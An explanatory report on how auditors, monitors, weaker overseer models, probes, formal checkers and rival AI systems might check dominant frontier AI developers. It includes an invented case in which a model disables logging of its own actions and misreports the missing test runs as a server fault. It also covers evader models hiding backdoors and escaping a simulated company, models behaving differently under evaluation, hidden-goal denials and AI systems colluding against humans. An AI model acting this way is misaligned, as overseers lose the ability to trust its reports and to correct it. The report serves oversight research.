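# External checks on dominant AI models: auditors, monitors and rivals

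## What is an external check on a dominant AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest models, and they know far more about their models than anyone else does. An external check is a person, an organisation or another AI system, outside the developer's control, that can detect harmful behaviour by the model or the company and help to limit it. Many other industries have such checks. Outside accountants audit listed companies, and American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. External checks on AI are newer and weaker. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*,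 AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains do.

A developer makes a model in a training run. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first using a huge body of text and then using practice tasks. The finished model can answer questions in a chat window. It can also work as an agent, using software to run programs, read files and search the web to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.

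Developers often use a model in their own work before releasing it to the public. Internal deployment is this use of a model by its developer, for instance to write code, generate training data or test the next model. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does such privileged work inside the company, even if customers can buy it too. The wider definition is more useful because a model on public sale may have powers inside the company that no customer's copy has. An internal version may read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper add that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

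### What dominance consists of

Brundage and colleagues define the frontier broadly, to include any developer whose models perform no more than a year behind the best. That includes several Chinese companies that give their models away. Dominance is a narrower category, limited to developers whose lead lets them resist outside pressure.

Part of that lead is capability. If one company's model can do work that no other model can, customers and governments that want that work done have no alternative.

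Computing power determines who can train the next model and who can run many copies of the current one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The American models took roughly 7 and 50 times as much computation as DeepSeek's, though Epoch labels both American figures speculative. Capability is not proportional to training computation, however. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot half a year after Grok 4, scored about the same on Epoch's general index with about one eighty-sixth of the training computation.

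Private knowledge is harder to measure. Outsiders can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons. They have no such evidence about an internal model, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, noted that outsiders could not tell whether internal systems go through the same testing as released ones. The situation has improved slightly since then. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of problems) for its Mythos model before releasing it, but Anthropic did so voluntarily and chose what to include.

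Customers can reach a closed model only through interfaces that its developer controls, and the developer also decides who may use it and for what. ORF Middle East, a think tank, puts the number of organisations with access to the most cyber-capable American models at a few hundred. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, tried to analyse an AI-driven attack on its own systems in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safety filters of hosted frontier models blocked it, and it turned to an open-weight model instead. Developers have similar influence over testers. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

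### Who does the checking, and what they check

The smallest kind of check is a monitor, an AI model or program that reads another model's outputs or actions and flags suspicious ones. Developers run their own monitors, but these are barely external because the developer can retune them or switch them off. A monitor becomes a real external check when someone else runs it or at least receives its alerts.

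Private evaluators such as METR, a research nonprofit, test models and review developers' safety claims. Those that check the claims against evidence and a stated standard are auditors in the strict sense. Governments have their own testers, notably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rival developers have the expertise, the chips and a commercial motive to find fault, but they usually see little more of a competitor's model than any customer does. Third parties whose systems a model damages act as a check involuntarily. They may notice the harm first, as Hugging Face did when its own detection system flagged the July intrusion.

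Any of these can examine the model's behaviour or the company's decisions, which require different evidence. A tester can settle, at least partly, whether a model helps with a cyberattack or lies about what it has done by running it. Running the model won't show whether the company will release it after a bad result, or whether a human reviews the changes that agents make to the training code. It also won't show how many employees use the helpful-only version, which refuses nothing even if the version being tested refuses every dangerous request.

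Brundage and colleagues call this mistake, judging the whole from an isolated part, an abstraction error. They want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and governance practices as well as its models, since a model can do harm even if it is never released outside the company. Auditors can also make the reverse error of treating good written procedures as proof that the model behaves well.

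### The four requirements

An external check limits a developer only if whoever carries it out sees the relevant facts, judges them correctly, and is free to report them, and the developer changes what it does as a result.

A developer's safety team uses an unreleased model as an agent. The model runs the safety tests on itself and writes up the results. One test measures whether it will turn off logging of its own actions when that would speed up a task. It does so in 30 of 200 runs. In the write-up, it reports 170 runs, all passed, and attributes the missing 30 to a server fault. Release is three weeks away, and the company has hired an outside auditor.

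If the auditor receives only the write-up, the conclusion will be wrong even if the reasoning is flawless, because the evidence leaves out the 30 runs. Brundage and colleagues describe most outside assessments as being in something like this position, since they rest on public information, which rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. More documents would not necessarily help. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Here, five minutes with the engineer who looks after the servers would be enough to learn that there was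 no fault that night.

Suppose the auditor now has the complete logs, including the record of the 30 runs, and a smaller AI model to read them. The smaller model accepts the explanation about the server, which is fluent and technically plausible, and nobody on the audit team knows the logging system well enough to doubt it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match the development team's in every role, which would be hard for a small field to provide.

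A model's behaviour can also make it harder to judge. Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied who the model seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but with supposed employees of AI labs, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did, so auditors have less evidence to work with.

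In another version of the invented case, the auditor spots the missing runs, but the contract lets the developer decide what is published. The developer redacts the passage and publishes the rest, or publishes the full report two months after the release. Rules against this are hard to write. Krywko describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which outside evaluators could publish their findings and Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Under the same terms, the developer in the invented case could still redact the workings of its logging system as security-sensitive, and the finding makes little sense without them.

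Finally, an auditor may lack leverage, the power to change what the developer does. Suppose the auditor publishes everything it finds in good time. The developer promises to look into the findings but releases the model on schedule because a rival's model is due the same month. No law or contract obliges the developer to wait, and no large customer threatens to leave. The public knows more than it did, but the auditor could not have changed the outcome by being better at finding problems.

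An external check works only if all four requirements hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the check would work in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). In practice the requirements are unlikely to be independent, because an auditor without the leverage to demand good access will probably get a restrictive contract too. Either way, an excellent monitor adds very little if nobody is allowed to publish its alerts or nobody has to act on them.

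### How far independent models trail

Judging a frontier model well depends partly on having good tools. The strongest AI tools fully outside a frontier developer's control are open-weight models, because their makers cannot alter or take back copies that others already have. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore roughly measures the capability gap between independent and leading systems.

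In May 2026 Epoch AI put that lag at four months on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag would grow to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

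Other measures give similar figures. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Tom's Hardware reported the estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent figure. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so much of any such figure depends on the day it is measured.

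The lag looks longer for cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through dozens of steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI says these results can't be extended to other capabilities, and it declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October,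 that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two institutions use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign of further closing.

An auditor may also have a model's weights but lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more accelerator chips. A small auditor would probably have to use a weaker model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

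All these measurements compare released models, but a developer may be using a better one internally. If a company uses each new model for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company's internal model. The three months are only an illustration, but developers do use models internally before release. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and ORF Middle East notes that one of the two OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face was more capable than the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may understate the gap, because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. It adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because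 their makers tune harder for the public ones.

A private lead may also grow, because a company can use its unreleased model to develop the next one. Anthropic has said that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, though this figure comes only from the company. If even part of that gain carries over into research, the next model will arrive sooner, and outsiders will not see the effect until that model is on sale.

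An auditor can avoid much of the lag by renting a closed model, either from the company under audit or from one of its rivals. The auditor's tools are then nearly as good as anything on the market, but the frontier developer that supplies them can withdraw access.

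## Can a weaker AI model catch a stronger one misbehaving?

An outside auditor will often have to judge a model with tools less capable than the model. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker supervisors, human or machine, judge stronger AI systems. Most studies test whether one method works. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the supervisor and the system it judges grows.

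### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between two AI models. An overseer tries to catch or stop misbehaviour, and an evader, usually the more capable of the two, tries to get away with it. Up to 14 models played one another in both roles, and each received two Elo ratings, one for its record as overseer and one for its record as evader. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two of them means anything. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the evader's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

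p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two equally rated players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of games, one 400 points behind wins 9.1%, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's skill at one game from its general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. They modeled skill as a function of general ability, g, using a line in three parts. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model cannot really play the game and its skill stays at a floor, E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, skill rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α is the slope. In this range, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points of skill if the slope is 0.5 and 200 if it is 2. Above g₂ the line is flat again because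 the model already plays as well as the game allows.

The first test used a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, and eventually 21, whatever the opponent does. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the results followed the three-part shape, with a floor, a rise, and then a ceiling once models had discovered the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated from the line, possibly because Chatbot Arena votes reflect people's preferences as well as a model's ability.

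### Four games with a weaker overseer

Unlike the four main games, the counting game involves no deception. The table's last column gives the overseer's estimated success rate against an evader 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates assume that the overseer works through intermediate models wherever that improves its odds.

| Game | The overseer's task | What more general ability does | Success rate |
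|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | Helps the overseer, not the evader | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | Helps both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | Helps both, the evader more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | Helps the overseer, hardly the evader | 9.4% |

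In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge reads the exchange without seeing any source text. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected the second result given the adversarial format, presumably because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. The pattern is nearly reversed in Backdoor Code, where the evader's skill rises steeply with general ability and the overseer's barely changes, so the overseer does worse against the evader with each new generation of models.

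Having two sides seems to matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which the judge heard from a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. As advisers got stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

The slopes explain only part of Debate's lead, since Wargames has similar slopes and the lowest score of the four games. Debate leads mostly because its judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas an overseer acting at random in the other games almost never wins. Debate's score of 51.7% is less than two points above chance. In Debate, neither the judges nor the debaters improved much with general ability on one of the four question sets, and each set contained only 20 questions.

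The steep slope in the Backdoor Code result is a little less alarming than it looks, because it reflects programming skill more than stealth. More capable evaders scored higher because they more often produced a fault that worked at all. Among faults that did work, those written by stronger models were no harder to spot. This holds at least for the models of early 2025 and for programs much simpler than real software.

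### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model is too weak to check a much stronger one directly, a developer could use models of intermediate strength. The trusted model checks a slightly stronger model. If that model passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next one, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

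Take the simplest case, in which a point of general ability is worth one point of skill in the game for overseers and evaders alike (both slopes equal 1). Let Δ_general be the evader's lead over the first overseer in general ability, Δ_game its lead in the game itself, and n the number of equal steps. Then

p = [1 + 10^((Δ_game − Δ_general + Δ_general/n)/400)]^(−n)

Suppose the evader is 400 points ahead of its overseer in both general ability and the game. A single overseer wins 9.1% of the time. Adding an intermediate model halfway between them reduces each gap to 200 points, and each overseer then wins 24.0% of the time. But both have to win, and the chance of that is only 5.8%, which is lower than with a single overseer.

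Now suppose the evader is still 400 points more capable in general, but the two are evenly matched in the game. The game must then favour the overseer, which would be 400 points ahead of an evader with the same general ability. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model, each overseer is 200 points ahead of the model it checks and wins 76.0% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time.

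An intermediate model narrows the gap in ability at each step but adds another step that can fail, so it helps only in games that already favour the overseer by a good margin. For a general gap of 400 points, the formula gives a margin of about 174 points, enough for an overseer to beat an evader of equal general ability 73% of the time. Adding more steps can lower the success rate, as in the favourable example, where a third step reduces it from 57.7% to 55.7%. The best number of steps grows with the gap. Engels and colleagues show that in games very hard for the evader, it approaches Δ_general × ln(10)/400, which is between two and three steps for a gap of 400.

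Changing the oversight task is therefore more useful than adding overseers to the chain. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from general ability than the evader does. Complete logs or the right to question staff would probably help an auditor in this way, since they make the auditor better at the task without making its tools more intelligent.

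The calculation assumes the steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another, and models with similar training may share the same blind spots. A chain also has to succeed again for each new generation of models. If each round fails with probability c and a single failure is permanent, the chance of getting through k rounds is (1 − c)^k. Even the best chain in the favourable example fails 42.3% of the time, so its chance of getting through two rounds is about one in three. If c were 1%, the chance would fall to half after 69 rounds.

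The percentages for the four games are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond any pair that played. The experiments ended in April 2025, when the strongest participant was a version of GPT-4o, and frontier models have advanced a great deal since. The evaders also deceived only because they were instructed to. The escape in Wargames is simulated. The players submit lists of planned actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI got out. The method is more reliable than these numbers. Someone who wants to rely on a weak monitor for a given task can measure both slopes for that task with current models and see whether the next generation is likely to help the monitor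 or the model it watches.

### Weak monitors on agent tasks

Newer experiments test monitors on records of agents' work. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares five monitor models, each using five strategies, on two types of task. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

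GPT-5 did well just by reading the agent's record. The older GPT-4o gained 0.31 from a "blind debate", in which the judge sees the arguments of two debaters but not the record. This is a very large gain, since guessing already scores 0.5. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less, whatever the strategy. Debate can therefore help a middling monitor a lot, but it did much less for a weak one, which may be an example of the floor in the three-part line. An auditor who can only afford to run a small model cannot count on a clever procedure to compensate for the model's weakness.

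More information can also make a monitor worse. In the same comparison, an agent's own reasoning sometimes misled the judge on tasks where the agent had cheated to get a better score. Arike, Moreno and colleagues found that current monitors often do better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions, and called this the less-is-more effect. The length of a record is a problem in itself. In *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), Yang, Muhamed and colleagues artificially lengthened the records of agents handling a bank transfer. Once the records passed 30,000 tokens (word fragments), standard monitors gave the harmless runs higher suspicion scores than the malicious ones. Chiodo's complaint about the auditor with a million documents seems to apply to AI auditors too.

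People have similar difficulties with a model that knows more than they do. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the cases an auditor cares about most.

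In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Structured research guidance from the model gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also revisited a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to be right. The original participants may have succeeded partly because they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That works only when people know things the model doesn't, which happens less often as models improve.

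Cost also keeps monitors weak. Having the most capable monitor read everything is very expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and save stronger ones for riskier activity, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But dangerous activity can go to a weaker monitor if it is wrongly sorted as low-risk.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well such arrangements work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which covers monitors that review records after the fact, identifies only two companies that have published anything about them. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack records, but not how many of those records pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every record that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice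 only the obvious cases.

### Reading the stronger model from the inside

The monitors above all read text. A probe is a lie detector that instead reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It can be a simple statistical classifier, far less intelligent than any chatbot, because the larger model has already done the difficult processing. A more capable model is usually harder to check, but if it also separates truth from falsehood more cleanly in its activations, the probe gets better as the model does.

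FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). Developers train chatbots partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. If the reviewer falls for plausible lies, training rewards lying. The tested method sends answers that a probe flags as suspicious to an expensive, reliable reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. In the experiment, which simulated both reviewers, the cheap one preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the reliable one preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

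The researchers then counted how many of the trained model's answers were lies that the probe missed. They used Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. Undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's. The rates can be this high despite the 99% setting because training can favour the kinds of lie that the probe misses, so the finished model's lies are not representative of those the probe was tuned on. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which introduced the method, found that models lied more as the detector's initial catch rate fell.

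False alarms are the main practical problem. When set to catch 90% of lies, the probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model, as long as its training examples resembled the answers it was checking. Probes trained on other material flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers from Llama and 43% to 67% from Qwen. A probe is of little use if it sends half of all honest answers to an expensive reviewer. The test was also artificial, because each lie contradicted something earlier in the conversation. A monitor that simply read the text would therefore have done better than the probe.

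A second FAR.AI team answered part of that criticism in October. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and used them to monitor agents, some of which were told to pursue a hidden task alongside the real one. On one set of simulated workplaces, the best probes had an AUC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The difference was more noticeable at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the much larger Kimi K3 did. The probes cost a fraction as much to run, and they generally improved with the size of the model they were reading. However, the text monitors did not have access to the agents' written reasoning, so the comparison leaves out the most powerful kind of text monitor.

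The more surprising test used models trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. No reader could identify these lies from the text alone, because an honest model could give the same denial word for word. Most of the models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which, according to the FAR.AI team, had found probes ineffective on them. The new probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUC above 90% for five of the eight models tested.

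A cruder method did about as well here as one of the best probes, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. One of the models had a hidden goal only with enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal when it was set to serve free users. The researchers suggest that in the second setting the model may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who tests a model in one role may therefore learn little about how it behaves in another.

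The experiment also showed that an outside checker can lose access to the models it relies on. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked requests. Hugging Face had the same problem when it investigated the attack on its systems in July. Probes avoid this problem but make an outside checker even more dependent on developers, because it can use a probe on a closed model only if the developer gives it access to the model's activations.

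It is not clear how long any of these methods will keep working. AISI interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, NGOs and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that current methods largely work on today's systems but rely on properties that are likely to erode. The most informative signal now is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. Future designs could reason internally instead, leaving no text to read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over, and whether watching actions and blocking dangerous ones would be enough if they did. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Some are already visible, such as models recognising when they are being tested.

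*Loss of Oversight* collects informed judgements and does not measure success rates like those Engels and colleagues estimated. Its question is also easier than theirs. Taylor (2026), summarising the report, notes that it concerns detecting bad behaviour in systems that come before the full automation of AI research, and leaves aside whether anyone could train a superhuman system safely. The report, published in May, called methods that read a model's internals promising but immature. The FAR.AI results from October make these methods look somewhat more mature, though the tests used simulated tasks and models instructed to misbehave.

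### Checkers that need no comparable intelligence

For some tasks, the gap in ability hardly matters. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in full formal detail. A small core program checks every step against fixed rules and, barring a bug in that program, rejects any invalid proof, even if its author is far more capable than any human. Lean can also list every axiom a proof relies on, so an author cannot secretly assume the conclusion.

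The counting game shows why this works. A program that uses the winning strategy for reaching 21 already plays perfectly, so a more intelligent opponent can't find a better strategy. Similarly, checking a proof step is a simple task that Lean's core program already does perfectly, even though finding the proof may have taken extraordinary ability. Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third.

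Lean cannot check whether a theorem states what the user wanted proved. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. An AI model writes the software, states the theorem and proves it, and Lean accepts the proof. But the theorem represents balances as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards, and Lean's subtraction on these stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. No balance could be negative, whatever the software did. The proof is valid but does not show that the software prevents overdrafts. Someone who understands both banking and Lean has to read the statement to notice this, and a more capable model can write statements that are longer and harder to read.

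Software tests have the same weakness in a milder form. In Backdoor Code, an evader's altered program counted only if it still passed all the tests written for the original, so the tests missed every successful hidden fault. A formal proof covers every input rather than a few, but it can still miss a fault if the statement of what the program should do is wrong or incomplete.

Simple checkers are therefore most useful to an auditor on narrow questions with exact answers, such as whether a piece of code meets an agreed specification. Nobody has an exact definition of honest advice or a harmful plan. A developer can still make some work checkable by requiring its model to supply a proof along with the code. The human reviewer then judges a short statement instead of a long program.

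### A predictor with a veto

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed a checker called Scientist AI for questions that have no exact answer (Bengio et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). It would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause serious harm. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system would block the action.

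The predictor is supposed to consider several theories instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose it gives 90% weight to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% weight to another on which the chance is 20%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so a system with a 1% threshold blocks the action. If the predictor had used only the most likely theory, its estimate would have been 0.1% and the system would have allowed the action.

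The main objection is that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. If it can estimate the consequences of any action, someone can repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, and then carry out the answers. The design's safety would then depend partly on who operates the predictor and what they are allowed to ask it. Critics also doubt that training for accurate prediction would reliably produce a system without goals of its own.

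An outside group would also find it hard to build such a predictor. To judge an unfamiliar action, the predictor has to foresee its consequences about as well as the agent does, so unlike Lean's core program, it could not be small. Building one would take much of the data, talent and computing power that make a developer dominant. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. That is enough for a research programme but a small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

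*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives some evidence about vetoes by weaker systems, using a simpler method. A strong agent proposes several actions and rates its preference for each. The options always include a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every option, and the system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default. It multiplies that sum by a caution setting, λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's rating. The action with the highest remaining score goes ahead. An action therefore keeps nearly all of its rating if no overseer scores it as more concerning than the default, and loses to the default if several score it as much more concerning.

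After each action, the system observes a loss of 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, then changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so caution keeps rising as long as more than one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that this holds the long-run rate of harm to the target even if the situations the agent faces are chosen to be as difficult as possible. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent that was editing code, and the measured rates of harm came close to the targets.

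The proof requires little intelligence from the overseers. If they are crude, λ rises until the agent mostly does nothing, which is safe but useless. But at least one overseer must score a harmful action differently from the default, or the action carries no penalty at any setting of λ. The system also needs a reliable way to learn afterwards whether an action did harm, and a strong agent's misbehaviour may be hard to recognise even then. The guarantee covers only the average over many actions, so it does not protect against a first harmful action that nobody can undo.

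## Can rival models and rival developers restrain the leader?

The overseers in the previous section are all weaker or simpler than the model they check. In a balance of power, by contrast, several advanced systems or companies each have a reason to expose the others' misconduct, so people don't have to trust any one of them.

### Systems that check one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the technical case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of a report he wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He thinks large tasks can be split among many AI systems, and that it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent that people must either align perfectly or lose control of. In his proposal, some models would compete to propose plans, others would compete to find problems with those plans,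 and people would use that advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people. Human organisations already work roughly like this, and they do things that no individual could.

Suppose a company needs a software update for a power grid. One model writes it, and three models from different makers look for faults, each earning a reward for every real fault it finds. A fault that the first model hid in the update would get through only if every reviewer either missed it or failed to report it. Drexler concludes that a group of systems can give trustworthy answers even if none of them is trustworthy.

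A group of models would barely count as an external check if the dominant developer supplied all of them. The same is true of a single monitor.

David Brin, a science-fiction author who trained as a physicist, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only rivalry with other powerful people, under agreed rules, has ever restrained the powerful, as in courts, markets and science. He expects AI systems to act too quickly for humans to follow soon, so he wants other AI systems to watch them and report bad behaviour in return for rewards such as extra memory or processing power.

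Brin thinks this requires AI systems to have separate, lasting identities, because nobody can hold a program responsible if it can copy itself endlessly or disappear into a larger system. Every system above some level of ability would keep a registered "soul kernel" in a particular piece of hardware. Customers and rival systems could query the kernel to confirm a system's identity, and refuse to do business with any system without one. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) contrasts this arrangement with three futures that he says most experts take for granted, in which AI systems serve a few corporations, spread without limit, or merge into one. In *The 50-Year Mistake* (Techstrong TV, 2026), an interview about his later book on the subject, *AIlien Minds* (Brin, 2026), he calls for a unique digital licence for every agent and for "white hat" AI systems to fight malicious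 ones.

Brin's scheme depends on rivals of relatively equal strength, which a market with a dominant developer lacks. The rewards could make this worse, because the strongest system would probably be the best at catching others, so it would collect the most processing power and pull further ahead. Someone also has to decide which denunciations are true. Brin openly declines to design the courts for this, and a human judge would be less capable than both the accuser and the accused. The judge would at least hear both sides, which seemed to help in the debate experiments.

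### Why the systems might cooperate instead

The usual objection is that the systems would collude. If twenty systems, each far more capable than any human, would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, critics see no reason to expect that a human arrangement would stop them. The systems could predict one another's behaviour and cooperate with any that were likely to do the same. People couldn't join the bargain because they can't predict the systems nearly as well. The result might be a balance of power among AI systems that excludes humans.

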